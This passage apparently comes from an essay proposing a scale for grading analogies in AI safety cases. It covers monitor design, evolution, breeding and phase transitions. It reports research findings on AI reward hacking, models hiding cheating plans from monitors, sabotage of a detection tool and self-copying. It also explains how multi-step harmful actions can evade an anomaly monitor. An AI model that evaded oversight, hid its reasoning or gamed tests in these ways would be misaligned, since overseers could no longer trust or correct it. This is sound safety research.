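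Because of how these cases were selected, a reviewer can't use them to estimate how likely a bridge claim is to be false, and shouldn't lower confidence in a safety case merely because Ariane 5 exploded. The cases show that long service, a duplicate unit or a 500-fold margin can each fail to protect against a particular difference. They can help a reviewer decide which differences to look for, but the reviewer needs evidence about the system being assessed to judge whether any are present.

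## A five-level scale for grading an analogy

Past failures suggest which differences to look for, but a reviewer also has to decide, before anything has gone wrong, how far to rely on an analogy. The five-level scale below is a new, untested proposal for doing that, and no industry uses it. It combines philosophers' checks on analogies, regulators' similarity rules and lessons from engineering failures.

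Toxicologists work from lists of questions when they predict one chemical's effects from another's. The list in *Internationalization of Read-Across as a Validated New Approach Method* starts with the purpose of the prediction and how much uncertainty that purpose allows, then turns to the chemicals. A reviewer of a safety case should likewise write down the claim and the grade it needs before grading the analogy. Otherwise the reviewer can easily decide afterwards that whatever grade the analogy got is good enough.

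### Six questions

The reviewer asks these in order:

1. Has the developer stated the source relation? "The old tool was safe because doctors could easily spot its errors" is a source relation. "The two tools are similar" isn't.
2. Is there good evidence for that relation in the source? A clean record shows that the source was safe, but not why. An experiment that removes the supposed cause is much better evidence.
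3. Has someone with a reason to find essential differences looked for them? The reviewer needs a list of the differences this person considered and the developer's answer to each, because "none found" may mean that nobody tried very hard.
4. Does the target lie within the range checked? The reviewer compares the two systems one quantity at a time, as the Columbia board did for the Crater formula. A single quantity outside the range makes the answer no, unless the developer can show that it doesn't matter.
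5. Has the bridge claim made a prediction that could have failed in the target? Someone has to write the prediction down before the test, and the target should be likely to fail the test if the bridge claim is false.
6. Does the analogy share assumptions with other evidence in the safety case?

The last question affects whether an analogy counts separately from others, not its grade. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares seven alignment techniques across seven failure modes, because extra layers of protection add nothing if they all fail in the same circumstances. Similarly, two analogies that depend on the same doubtful assumption should count as one.

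### What each grade permits

| Grade | What it requires | What the safety case may use it for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0: illustration | Nothing. An analogy also gets 0 if it has no stated source relation, or if evidence has revealed an essential difference | Explaining an idea |
| 1: reason to investigate | Yes to question 1, and no known essential difference | Putting a hazard or hypothesis on the list to investigate |
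| 2: weak support | Yes to questions 1 to 3, though some possible differences may remain open | Adjusting a prior, but no claim may rest on it alone |
| 3: support tested within a range | Yes to questions 1 to 5, with an answer to every difference raised | Supporting a sub-claim within the stated range, with a margin for error |
| 4: prediction from matched quantities | As for 3, plus a justified list of the quantities that matter, measurements of each in both systems, and a numerical prediction that came true within an error set in advance | Supporting a quantitative claim within that range |

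A grade applies to one analogy used for one claim. The same analogy can get a 3 for one claim and a 0 for another, since a difference between the two systems may matter to only one of the claims. Several independent grade 2 analogies can shift a prior further than one can, but together they still don't make a grade 3, because nobody has tested any of them in the target system.

An analogy needs only grade 1 to raise a hazard, but at least grade 3 to rule one out. This is because a false alarm usually leads to an unneeded test, while false reassurance can allow harm that a test would have prevented. Crater's alarming prediction for Columbia was too unreliable to settle whether the wing was safe, but as a grade 1 warning it was enough to justify photographing the wing.

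The rule is hard to meet when the hazard is too dangerous to create on purpose. Developers can often work around this difficulty by testing a harmless prediction of the same bridge claim, for example by planting fake passwords for a model to steal. If no one can safely test any of the claim's predictions, the analogy stays at grade 2 and the developer has to find other evidence.

A developer can raise a grade by doing the missing work or by narrowing the claim. Narrowing is often easier, and it is acceptable as long as the rest of the safety case uses the narrower claim. A grade falls when a prediction fails, when someone finds a new difference, or when the source turns out to have been less safe than people thought, as happened with the early metal hips.

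### A worked example: from bank fraud to AI agents

In this invented example, with invented numbers, a company plans to let AI agents maintain its software with little supervision. A monitor will score each action by how unusual it is for that agent and send the top 1% to human reviewers, who can block them. According to the safety case, this process will catch at least 85% of harmful actions, such as deleting backups or copying passwords, because "a similar system has proved highly effective against bank fraud". This claim helps rule out a hazard, so the analogy needs grade 3.

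As written, it gets a 0. The developer has named a similar system without saying why that system worked.

The developer then adds that the bank's monitor catches fraud because thieves' purchases are usually out of character for the account holder. The bridge claim is that harmful actions are just as out of character for an AI agent. Nobody has shown that this is false, so the analogy rises to grade 1. The company now has a good reason to try the monitor, but not to rely on it.

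The bank has records of 10,000 confirmed frauds, of which the monitor flagged 9,500. These figures are fairly trustworthy because customers notice when money goes missing, so the bank hears about most of the frauds the monitor misses. The bank also once ran the monitor without customers' purchase histories, and the share of frauds it caught fell to 50%. This is good evidence for the source relation.

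Next, the company pays an outside reviewer for each plausible difference they find. The reviewer finds two:

- The bank retrains its monitor every week on frauds that customers report. Nobody would report an AI agent's harmful action if the monitor missed it. The developer replies that the bank once stopped retraining for three months and the monitor did almost as well, and limits the claim to the first three months of use.
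- A thief normally has to make at least one odd purchase. An agent could divide a harmful task into many steps that each look ordinary. The developer has no answer to this.

The analogy is now at grade 2. It can't go higher while the second difference remains open, and nobody has tested the bridge claim on the agents.

The developer therefore runs an experiment in which outsiders plant 300 harmless imitations of harmful actions in the agents' work. Of these, 200 imitate harm done in a single step and 100 imitate harm spread over several steps. The developer predicts beforehand that the monitor will flag at least 90% of each kind.

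| Planted actions | Flagged | Prediction of at least 90% | Grade before | Grade after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 in a single step | 190 (95%) | Came true | 2 | 3 |
| 100 spread over several steps | 31 (31%) | Failed | 2 | 0 |

One experiment raised the grade for single-step actions and lowered it for actions spread over several steps, which the combined result of 74% would have hidden. With 190 of the 200 planted single-step actions caught, the true detection rate for actions like these is probably above about 92%, at 95% confidence. The safety case claims only 85%, which leaves a margin in case real harmful actions are harder to spot than imitations. For actions spread over several steps, the reviewer's suspicion turned out to be an essential difference, so the company needs another safeguard, such as a monitor that looks at a whole week's work together.

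The safety case also cites a weekly audit as a second safeguard. But the auditors use the monitor's scores to choose which work to read, so they will tend to miss what the monitor misses. Under question 6, the reviewer can't treat the audit as independent support.

The experiment would support most of the 85% claim even if the developer deleted the bank analogy. The bank's record helps mainly with single-step actions that the outsiders didn't think of, because it shows that this kind of monitor can catch many kinds of real wrongdoing. An analogy is often less important by the time it reaches grade 3, because the best way to test a bridge claim is to collect evidence about the target.

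Grade 4 would require something like a formula. Suppose the monitor's scores for ordinary and harmful actions follow bell curves of the same width, with the harmful ones centred d standard deviations higher. If the monitor flags the top fraction α of ordinary actions, the share of harmful actions it catches is

Φ(d − z),

where z is the cut-off for α, in standard deviations above the ordinary average, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. Flagging 1% puts z at 2.33, so with d = 4 the monitor catches Φ(1.67), or about 95%. This matches both the bank's record and the result for single-step actions. If the reviewers had time for only half as many alerts, z would rise to 2.58 and the formula would predict 92%.

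The developer could measure d for both systems, check that the curves have the assumed shape, and predict a catch rate of 92%, give or take two percentage points. Measuring the rate that precisely would take about 700 planted actions. If the prediction came true, the analogy could support numerical claims about single-step actions for cut-offs between 0.5% and 1%. The formula would not help with actions spread over several steps, because each step might have an ordinary score.

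### When a grade expires

A grade is valid only for the versions of the source and target that the reviewer examined. In the example, retraining the agents could change which actions are normal for them, and giving them access to the monitor's code could teach them to avoid the monitor. After a change like this, grades 3 and 4 should drop to 2 until someone repeats the test. If the change may have created a new difference between the source and target, the developer also has to answer question 3 again.

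The company may not know that something has changed. Lee and colleagues point out that many AI applications depend on models that another company maintains and can update without notice. The owner of such an application should get that company to promise notice of updates, or check the model's version automatically and treat the grade as expired when the version changes. Giving the grade a fixed expiry date also helps, because people can start using an unchanged system in new ways.

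OpenAI's guidelines for frontier training runs reportedly include a similar trigger. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate a safety case, such as a new security hole, the company must immediately start its plan for pausing all affected runs. An expired grade would rarely justify such a drastic step, but the safety case should state in advance which claims would no longer hold if a grade expired and what the developer would do then.

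### Independent graders and dissent reports

At least two people who didn't write the safety case should grade each important analogy, without seeing each other's grades or the developer's. They should record their answers to the six questions as well as the grade, so that they can trace any disagreement.

Graders will disagree fairly often. *Accuracy and reliability of forensic handwriting comparisons* measured how often trained examiners reached the same conclusion about the same samples, on a five-level scale from "written" by a given person to "not written". Two examiners chose the same level only 40.4% of the time, but were within one level of each other 84.5% of the time. Only 1.2% of pairs directly contradicted each other. People choosing at random would match 20% of the time and come within one level 52% of the time. The examiners did much better than chance, but anyone relying on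 a single examiner's exact level would be overconfident.

More detailed rules would not remove the problem. Chemists use a written decision tree, the Cramer scheme, to sort substances into classes by likely toxicity. *Evaluating the consistency of judgments derived through both in silico and expert application of the Cramer classification scheme* compared experts' classifications with those of software that applied the tree. The classifications matched for 69–72% of substances, with a weighted kappa between 0.47 and 0.57 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

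If two graders are one level apart after discussion, the safety case should use the lower grade when the analogy is meant to reassure and the higher one when it is meant to warn. If they are further apart, they may well have read the bridge claim differently, and the developer should rewrite it before they grade the analogy again. Graders should disagree less about the boundary between grades 2 and 3, which is the most important one, than about the boundary between 1 and 2, because they can look up whether a test took place and whether the prediction came true, but they have to judge whether evidence is "good".

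The dissent report in OpenAI's guidelines already has to include an independent assessment of the risk, so it is a natural place to answer question 3. For each analogy that supports a reassuring claim, the dissenter could also name the difference most likely to make the analogy fail and suggest a test. The senior leaders who can veto the run, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would then see the developer's grade next to the dissenter's.

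A dissenter employed by the developer may have reasons to go easy on a colleague's argument. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just fired, told the company's oversight bodies that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak openly. Wang had co-led the company's safety cases programme. This is only their side of a dispute, but people who fear for their jobs will not look as hard for essential differences. This is another reason to bring in the outside "safety-case red-teamers" that Barrett and colleagues recommend, at least to check the analogies the developer uses to rule out severe hazards.

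### Objections to the scale

The grades from 0 to 4 rank analogies but don't measure how good they are, so it makes no sense to average them or to call a 4 twice as good as a 2. Words would work just as well as numbers, though people might read too much into those too. Barrett and colleagues accept that credible numerical estimates of confidence are very hard to get, but they expect that trying to get them will produce better safety cases. Grading analogies may also lead to better safety cases, although so far that is only a hope.

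Researchers could test the scale by collecting old analogies whose outcomes are known, including many that held up, and giving them to graders who don't know what happened. If the analogies with grade 3 held up no more often than those with grade 1, the scale would be worthless. Lee and colleagues propose a registry in which agencies and oversight bodies would store and share verified safety cases. If the registry also recorded grades and later outcomes, researchers with access could run the same test on analogies about AI systems.

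Gaming is a more serious worry, because a grade could easily become part of the approval that lets a company keep taking risks. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, criticises proposals to make a company halt development if outside auditors find its safety case unconvincing. Westover argues that nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe, so the auditors would be making unprincipled judgements under heavy pressure to let development continue. Companies would then carry on taking risks "with a stamp of approval", and auditors might favour some companies over others.

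A reviewer can look for signs of some kinds of gaming. The easiest kind is to choose a flattering source. In the fraud example, the monitor's maker might have sold it to five banks and cited the one where it worked best. The *Guidance on the use of read-across for chemical safety assessment* addresses the same problem by contrasting source chemicals chosen by a justified method with those chosen by "personal choice". A developer should likewise list the other sources it considered and explain why it rejected them. It should also state the range before seeing the results and let outsiders design the test.

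These precautions make cheating easier to notice, but they can't force an auditor who notices it to act. Westover's objection is mainly about incentives, and a grading scale does little to change them. The scale might make a bad decision easier to criticise later, if the developer has to publish the answers behind each grade.

The philosophical objection is Norton's case against general schemas for analogy. The six questions are such a schema, and they leave the reviewer to judge what counts as "good evidence" or an "essential" difference. A rule for judging the evidence would need further rules for causal evidence, statistical evidence and so on. Norton raised the same regress against Bartha's model.

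Bartha replies that he never meant to offer a logic of analogy, and that criteria can guide people without guaranteeing the right answer. He imagines an enthusiastic advocate presenting an analogy to a polite and moderately sceptical critic, with a standard of proof that depends on the setting. The scale works in much the same way, but a safety case needs a more demanding critic. The scale also requires much of what Norton wants, because questions 2 to 5 are about particular facts, and if an inference with grade 3 is sound, it is sound because of those facts.

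Norton and Bartha would still disagree about analogies at the bottom of the scale. Archaeologists have used knowledge of the San people of southern Africa, whose images can represent religious ideas and hallucinations, to interpret similar images in European caves that are some 20,000 years old. Bartha notes that nobody can state a plausible general fact that covers both, so the inference has no justification on Norton's account. On this scale it would get a 1, which is enough to justify looking for more evidence. A developer could use an analogy that weak to add a hazard to its list, but not to remove one.

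## Grading analogies with evolution and organisms

The best-known analogy in the debate about AI risk compares training an AI model with natural selection. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left many descendants, yet people use contraception and eat more sugar than is good for them. Training favours models that score well, so it may also produce systems with aims that nobody intended. People also use the comparison to argue that AI capabilities will suddenly jump, and that AI systems will compete with one another and with us. Each conclusion depends on a different fact about biology, so each needs its own grade.

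### The argument about goals

A neural network's behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In gradient descent, the standard training method, a program repeatedly nudges all the weights in whatever direction improves the network's score. Developers choose how to score the behaviour, but they don't write the network's aims.

| | Source: human evolution | Target: training an AI model |
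| --- | --- | --- |
| Shared features | Selection depended on what organisms did, whatever drove them to do it | Training depends on what the model does, whatever produces the behaviour |
| Differences | Selection changed genes, and nobody planned or corrected the result | Training changes the network itself, and developers choose the data and correct errors |
| Unknowns | How much of what people want comes from their genes | What aims, if any, a model has |
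| Inferred feature | People want many things besides descendants (observed) | The model has aims that differ from what training rewarded (inferred) |

The source relation is that selection spread any drive that led to more offspring in the ancestral environment, including drives that stopped doing so when the environment changed. The bridge claim is that training can likewise produce drives that earn high scores in training but have different results in new situations.

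Good evidence supports the source relation. Beavers plug holes when they hear running water, but in experiments they ignored visible leaks that researchers had silenced. They respond to a sound that usually comes with a leak, even when it is a poor guide. The example comes from *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an essay on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

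*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gave the argument a precise form. It considers models that search through possible actions for the ones that best meet some internal objective. Training selects such a model for its score, so the internal objective only has to agree with the score on the training examples. In the paper's example, an agent learns to reach the door in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to look for doors or to look for red things, and its training scores would be the same either way. Testing it in a maze with a blue door and some other red object would show which it had learned. The paper mentions evolution only as "an evocative analogy (and, to some extent, an existence proof)", and warns that the comparison won't hold up under close scrutiny.

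Yudkowsky and Soares draw a much stronger conclusion. They expect a superintelligent AI to pursue something alien to us and to cause our extinction as a side effect if developers make it by rewarding behaviour without knowing what produces it. They compare these developers to natural selection rather than to an engineer. In their view, this process most easily finds shallow mechanisms, like a squirrel's urge to hoard nuts. Greater intelligence then widens the gap between the drive and its original function, as it did when people invented junk food.

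A reviewer therefore has to grade both the claim that training can produce unintended aims and the claim that a very capable system's aims would almost certainly have little to do with what its developers wanted.

### Whether the differences matter

Natural selection changed genomes, and a genome doesn't specify a mind. The human genome has roughly three billion base pairs at two bits each, or about 750 megabytes, which is far too little to list the brain's 100 trillion or so connections. The genome builds a brain that then learns, whereas gradient descent sets a network's connections directly. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* (2026) concludes that evolution's failure to make people care about fitness is extremely weak evidence about training. It would be fairer to compare evolution to developers who chose only a network's architecture and a few settings, but nobody tries to align a model that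 way.

Quintin Pope (2023), in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, adds that people in the ancestral and modern environments are separate "training runs". A child today who loves ice cream learned to love it by eating it. The child is therefore a new system that learned in the modern environment, whereas the worry about AI concerns a system that has already been trained and then enters a new environment.

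The strength of this objection depends on how much learning within a lifetime matters, which is unsettled in psychology. Replying to CuriousApe11 (2023), in *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*, the researcher Steven Byrnes agrees that evolution mostly designed a learning algorithm, but notes that others, such as the psychologist Steven Pinker, think such learning is less important. If genes fix much of what people want, an ancient and a modern human are more like the same trained system in two environments.

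A speaker in *The Standard Analogy* argues that these differences don't matter, because the concept of fitness appears nowhere in human motivation. Language models, by contrast, can explain their developers' aims in detail. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent*, a 2026 post, takes this as a reason for hope but concedes that a model can understand an aim without adopting it.

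Developers can also choose the training data and retrain a model that misbehaves, and nobody did this for our ancestors. A developer who noticed the red-door problem could add blue doors. But corrections also act on behaviour, so they can miss the underlying drive, and they are an advantage over natural selection only if the developer can see what has gone wrong. In March 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported that when they penalised a model for planning to cheat in its written reasoning, it often went on cheating but stopped writing down the plan.

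### Testing the claim on trained models

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* also argues that the analogy is out of date. When predicting the casualties of a future war, it is reasonable to start from the fact that most wars have fewer than a million. It would be absurd to estimate the casualties of a current war that way, because even poor reports from the war itself are better evidence. Researchers can now examine trained models directly, so they should do that instead of arguing from human evolution.

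Some of their experiments closely resemble the red-door example. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues trained agents on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agents often ignored it and ran to the end. Placing the coin randomly in a small share of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. The agents had acquired an unintended drive, as the evolution argument predicts, but developers who knew about it could largely remove it with better data.

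Much of the recent evidence concerns reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing the task as intended. In June 2025 METR reported that OpenAI's o3 model tried to cheat in about 30% of its runs on one set of AI research tasks, but in fewer than 1% on a larger set of mostly software tasks. In one case, o3 was supposed to write a faster program but instead found the correct answer that the scoring software had already calculated and returned it.

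Such results support the evolution argument less than they seem to, because a model that cheats for a high score is probably doing what its training rewarded, so the fault is in the scoring. People who use contraception, by contrast, depart from what selection favoured. Flattery, which Yudkowsky and Soares offer as a present-day example, has the same problem, since users' ratings rewarded it. A proper test of the bridge claim needs a model that does something its training did not reward.

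In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class.

In November, a team at Anthropic that included Hubinger taught a model about ways to cheat, then trained it on real coding tasks with scoring that it could exploit. Once the model had learned to cheat, it began to misbehave in other ways. When the researchers asked it to help build a tool for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the tool 12% of the time, although nobody had rewarded it for sabotage. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable cut the wider misbehaviour by 75–90%, even though it still cheated.

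These experiments show that training can produce behaviour that nobody rewarded or wanted, but the way this happened has no clear parallel in evolution. The models had already been trained on a vast amount of human writing, and they seem to have learned what sort of character would cheat or hide flaws, then behaved like that character more widely. The researchers had also set up conditions that made this behaviour likely, and small changes to Anthropic's normal training did not readily cause it.

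The modest claim, that training can produce drives that depart from the training signal in new situations, gets a 3. Hubinger and colleagues described in 2019 what such a failure would look like, and the coin experiment could have failed to find one. The difference between genomes and weights doesn't affect the result, because the experiment was on a network's weights. The grade covers only the kinds of model and training that researchers have tested. By now the claim would also pass the deletion test without evolution. A commenter on *The Evolution Argument Sucks* makes the general point that knowing a network achieves a low error doesn't tell you how it does so, and you therefore can't be confident how it will behave in unfamiliar conditions.

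The claim that a very capable system's aims would almost certainly be far from the intended ones gets a 1, which is too low a grade to support "almost certainly". The claim has a source relation, but no experiment shows why human aims ended up so far from fitness. The limits of a genome may explain most of the gap, in which case the analogy exaggerates the danger. People also disagree about the size of the gap, since many humans want children and hope that people like themselves will live on.

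### A sudden jump in capability

Human abilities have grown enormously while the brain has changed little. Some writers infer from this that training will produce an AI system that suddenly starts improving much faster than training could improve it. Soares named this scenario the "sharp left turn".

Pope thinks the human jump had a cause that AI development lacks. An animal learns throughout its life, but nearly all of what it learns dies with it. Culture let people pass on some of what they learned. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. Even if culture preserved only one part in 10,000 of what each generation learned, it would accumulate knowledge about 100,000 times as fast as evolution did. AI developers spend most of their computing power on training a few large models, not on learners that they delete before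 making one small change to the design.

Pope draws the contrast with animals too sharply, because young chimpanzees learn to use tools by watching their mothers. But his explanation requires only that people preserve far more of what they learn than animals do. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects to his further claim that we shouldn't cite evolution at all once we understand the human jump and know that its cause is absent from AI. It argues that this standard would rule out most arguments from past cases.

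The argument from human history for a jump gets a 0. It depends on the bottleneck that culture removed, and a source relation that is missing from the target is an essential difference in Hesse's sense. The reply is right that this one failed inference doesn't discredit every use of evolution. Someone could revive the argument by finding a similar bottleneck in AI. For example, models normally keep little of what they work out in one conversation when they start the next, so pooling those lessons might speed up progress. That version would get a 1, since nobody has shown that the gain would be anything like 100,000-fold.

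A jump could still happen for other reasons. Pope names two: AI systems may speed up AI research, and they may gather new training data for themselves. A forecaster can study both directly.

### Natural selection among AI systems

Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that AI development is, or soon will be, a case of natural selection, rather than merely resembling it. The biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection, and anything that meets them undergoes it, including software. A reviewer therefore has to check whether AI development meets these conditions, not how many ways AI systems resemble animals.

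| Condition | How AI systems could meet it | What complicates the picture |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Variation: individuals differ | Companies and users adapt models for many purposes | All copies of a model share the same weights |
| Retention: later versions resemble earlier ones | Developers reuse weights, data and designs | Developers also copy rivals and redesign whole systems |
| Differential fitness: some variants spread more than others | People adopt the models they find most useful | People control which models get copied |

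Researchers disagree about how well AI meets the first condition. *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (2026) maintains that modern AI does not naturally have heritable variation, because many models are single, monolithic systems. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) points out that the answer depends on what counts as an individual. A million copies of one model could count as a million individuals or as one.

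Even if AI systems meet all three conditions, the conditions don't determine which traits will spread. Hendrycks expects selfish traits to spread, meaning those that help a system propagate at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends it. He argues that under competitive pressure, a company whose agent follows the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" will beat one whose agent never breaks the law.

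The Price equation, a general formula for how traits change under selection, shows what this prediction depends on. Harris (2026) derives it in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*. Let z be a trait, f the number of copies an individual leaves, and z̄ and f̄ their averages. Then

change in z̄ = Cov(f/f̄, z) + average change in z from parent to copy,

where parents with more copies count for more in the last average. Suppose 20 of 100 AI agents cut corners. Customers make 1.5 copies of each of these, on average, and one copy of each of the others, so the next generation has 30 corner-cutters out of 110, or 27%. The covariance term accounts for the whole rise. If inspectors discard half of the corner-cutting copies, the share falls to 15 out of 95, or 16%. If developers instead retrain 10 of the 30 to behave, the second term outweighs the first and the share falls to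 18%. The agents meet Lewontin's conditions in all three cases.

*The Selfish Machine*, by Boudry and Friederich, uses dogs to make this objection. Selection made wild animals selfish because nobody was choosing which ones bred. A dog that attacked people was often killed or left no offspring, so selection among dogs mostly favoured the opposite traits.

People's preferences already affect which models last. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model too flattering, partly through training on users' ratings. When the company replaced GPT-4o that August, users who were attached to it complained, and OpenAI brought it back for paying customers. Two episodes with one product can't show whether developers more often resist this kind of pressure or give way to it. To test Hendrycks's prediction, researchers would have to measure whether selfish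 behaviour makes models spread faster, whether their successors inherit it, and whether developers' checks outweigh the advantage.

The argument is stronger for AI systems that reproduce without human control. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's *Evolvable AI* (2026) distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which nobody does. Boudry agrees that ecosystem scenarios would be very dangerous but thinks the paper overstates how close they are. Their *Reply to Boudry* (2026) cites experiments in which AI systems copied themselves, in some cases by exploiting security flaws, but accepts that this ability did not itself evolve. Copying also isn't enough for natural selection, because the copies have to differ and pass on their differences.

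The reply also warns that breeders can judge a complex AI system only by its outward behaviour, which makes rare failures hard to find. An older experiment with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves with random errors, supports this. The researcher Charles Ofria tried to stop his organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster by testing each mutant separately and removing the fast ones. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and stop copying during it.

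This also weakens one of Boudry and Friederich's arguments. They suspect that worries about evolved deception are circular, because an AI would need selfish aims before it had any reason to hide them, but Ofria's programs had no aims. Harris reaches a similar conclusion mathematically, finding that if deceiving human judges adds to an AI's fitness, selection favours deception as well as real ability. He suggests that objective tests might reduce the risk, but automatic scoring didn't stop o3 from cheating.

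For models whose reproduction people control, the inference from wild animals to selfish AI gets a 0, because the people choosing the models can reverse the result. There may still be a good case for worry, but it needs evidence about how companies and customers choose. For systems that copy themselves freely and pass on their differences, the inference gets a 2. Evidence from animals and digital organisms supports the source relation well, and critics have looked hard for differences between organisms and AI systems. One possible difference is still unresolved, which is that advanced AI systems might plan their own redesign instead of leaving it to blind selection.

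A reviewer needs to know which of these grades applies to a particular system. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) call for measurable thresholds that would show when a deployment has become evolvable enough to need special controls.

### Domestication as a reassuring analogy

If breeders could turn wolves into dogs, perhaps developers can make AI systems trustworthy by rewarding good behaviour. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* argues for this comparison over the one with natural selection, because breeders and developers both choose the environment and what to reward in it. A developer who used the breeding analogy to rule out a hazard would need a grade of 3.

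The source relation is that friendliness became more common because breeders let the friendliest animals reproduce and friendliness is partly inherited. An experiment that the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began in 1959 supports this. He bred only the tamest foxes from fur farms, and within ten generations some pups wagged their tails and sought out people, while foxes from unselected lines remained wary. The bridge claim is that rewarding good behaviour in training makes a model behave well in every setting the safety case covers.

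Some of the differences favour AI developers. A breeder has to wait for a useful mutation or combination of genes, while gradient descent adjusts every weight towards the behaviour the developer wants. But breeders can miss traits they don't test for. The Lenape potato, bred in the 1960s for making crisps, turned out to contain dangerous amounts of a natural toxin, and growers had to give it up. A capable model may also recognise a test, which a fox can't. Boudry and Friederich themselves warn that a domesticated animal isn't necessarily safe. Domestication only requires that people control an animal's reproduction, and people have bred dogs to fight.

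Anthropic's November 2025 experiment tested the bridge claim. The researchers took the model that had learned to cheat and gave it ordinary safety training based on chat-like conversations. The model then behaved well in similar conversations but kept misbehaving in many agentic tasks.

The analogy therefore gets a 3 for the claim that rewarding good behaviour makes it more common in settings like those used in training, although a developer could show this without the analogy. It gets a 0 for the claim that the good behaviour will carry over to quite different settings. One clear failure is enough to refute a claim about all settings, although the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training fails this way, because the researchers deliberately led this model to cheat. Dog breeders can usually watch their animals in the kind of home where they will live, but a developer has to approve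 a general-purpose model before people use it for things nobody has tried.

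## Grading analogies with physics, markets and organisations

Some other analogies with AI come from fields that have exact theories or controlled experiments. This makes them easier to test, but it can also make a loose analogy look more rigorous than it is.

### Sudden gains in ability as phase transitions

Water at normal pressure stays liquid up to 100°C and then turns to steam. In a phase transition like this, a small change in conditions reorganises the whole system. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) sets out the two quantities physicists use to describe these transitions. The control parameter is the condition that changes, such as temperature. The order parameter is a large-scale measure of the system's state, such as the density of water or the magnetisation of iron.

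In a first-order transition the order parameter jumps, as density does when water boils. In a second-order transition it grows smoothly from zero, as magnetisation does when hot iron cools below about 770°C. Fluctuations become very large near a second-order transition, so physicists can detect that it is approaching.

Researchers have borrowed terms from physics to describe "emergent abilities", which small language models lack and larger ones have. *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (2025) models them as a thermodynamic phase transition, in which a growing model's ability to make inferences jumps once its stored knowledge crosses a threshold. If that is right, a dangerous ability could appear between one safety test and the next.

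Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that such jumps come from the researcher's choice of metric. Suppose a model adding large numbers gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others. It then gets a ten-digit answer right with probability p¹⁰, so as p rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the share of fully correct answers rises from 0.1% to 3% to 35%. The model has improved steadily, but a score that gives no partial credit makes the improvement look sudden. Quanta Magazine reported that when the three researchers used metrics that gave partial credit, the ability to add grew gradually and predictably.

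This explanation doesn't cover every case. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored two sets of exam questions using the probability a model gave to the correct answer. Performance still improved sharply once the model's average prediction error in training fell below a certain level. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, criticises the score that Schaeffer and colleagues used to detect jumps. Results of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% from four models of increasing size would fall below the score's threshold for emergence, although the last step is plainly a jump. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, concludes that the choice of metric explains only some of the reported cases.

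A real jump still isn't necessarily a phase transition. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) found a large change in how models represent legal reasoning between 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and says the change "resembles symmetry-breaking in physical phase transitions". Comparing two sizes so far apart can't show where the change happened or whether it was sudden.

The best-tested correspondence is in a very small network. Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, trained a network with a single attention layer, the part of a language model that sets how much each word in a text affects the processing of another. Its task was to copy the preceding symbol in a sequence. They described its attention as a mixture of two patterns:

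attention = c₁ × (every position equally) + c₂ × (only the preceding position).

The coefficients c₁ and c₂ are the order parameters, and the number of training sequences, P, is the control parameter. For the standard form of attention, the theory predicts a first-order transition at a value of P that grows roughly as L(ln L)², where L is the sequence length. In one set of experiments, the trained networks switched abruptly to copying at about 300 sequences. The predicted boundary also held as the researchers varied the sequence length and the number of symbols. A simplified form of attention had a second-order transition instead, followed by a gradual shift to copying.

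| | Iron | Language models, as people usually describe them | The copying network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control parameter | Temperature | Model size, data or training time | Number of training sequences |
| Order parameter | Magnetisation | A test score, which depends on the scoring rule | How strongly attention favours the preceding symbol |
| Near the transition | Fluctuations grow | No agreed prediction | No warning with standard attention |

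The phase-transition description gets a 3 for single-layer networks on this task. It doesn't get a 4 because Lavie and colleagues derived the boundary from the network's own equations and didn't match the network's quantities to those of a physical system, which dimensional analysis would require.

The analogy with magnets gets a 2 for the claim that a large model could suddenly acquire a dangerous ability. Critics have looked hard for differences between magnets and models, but nobody has tested the theory on a large model. The nearest evidence concerns induction heads, parts of a language model that help it continue a repeated sequence by copying earlier text. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads form abruptly, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training. This is direct evidence that abilities can appear suddenly, and it doesn't depend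 on the analogy.

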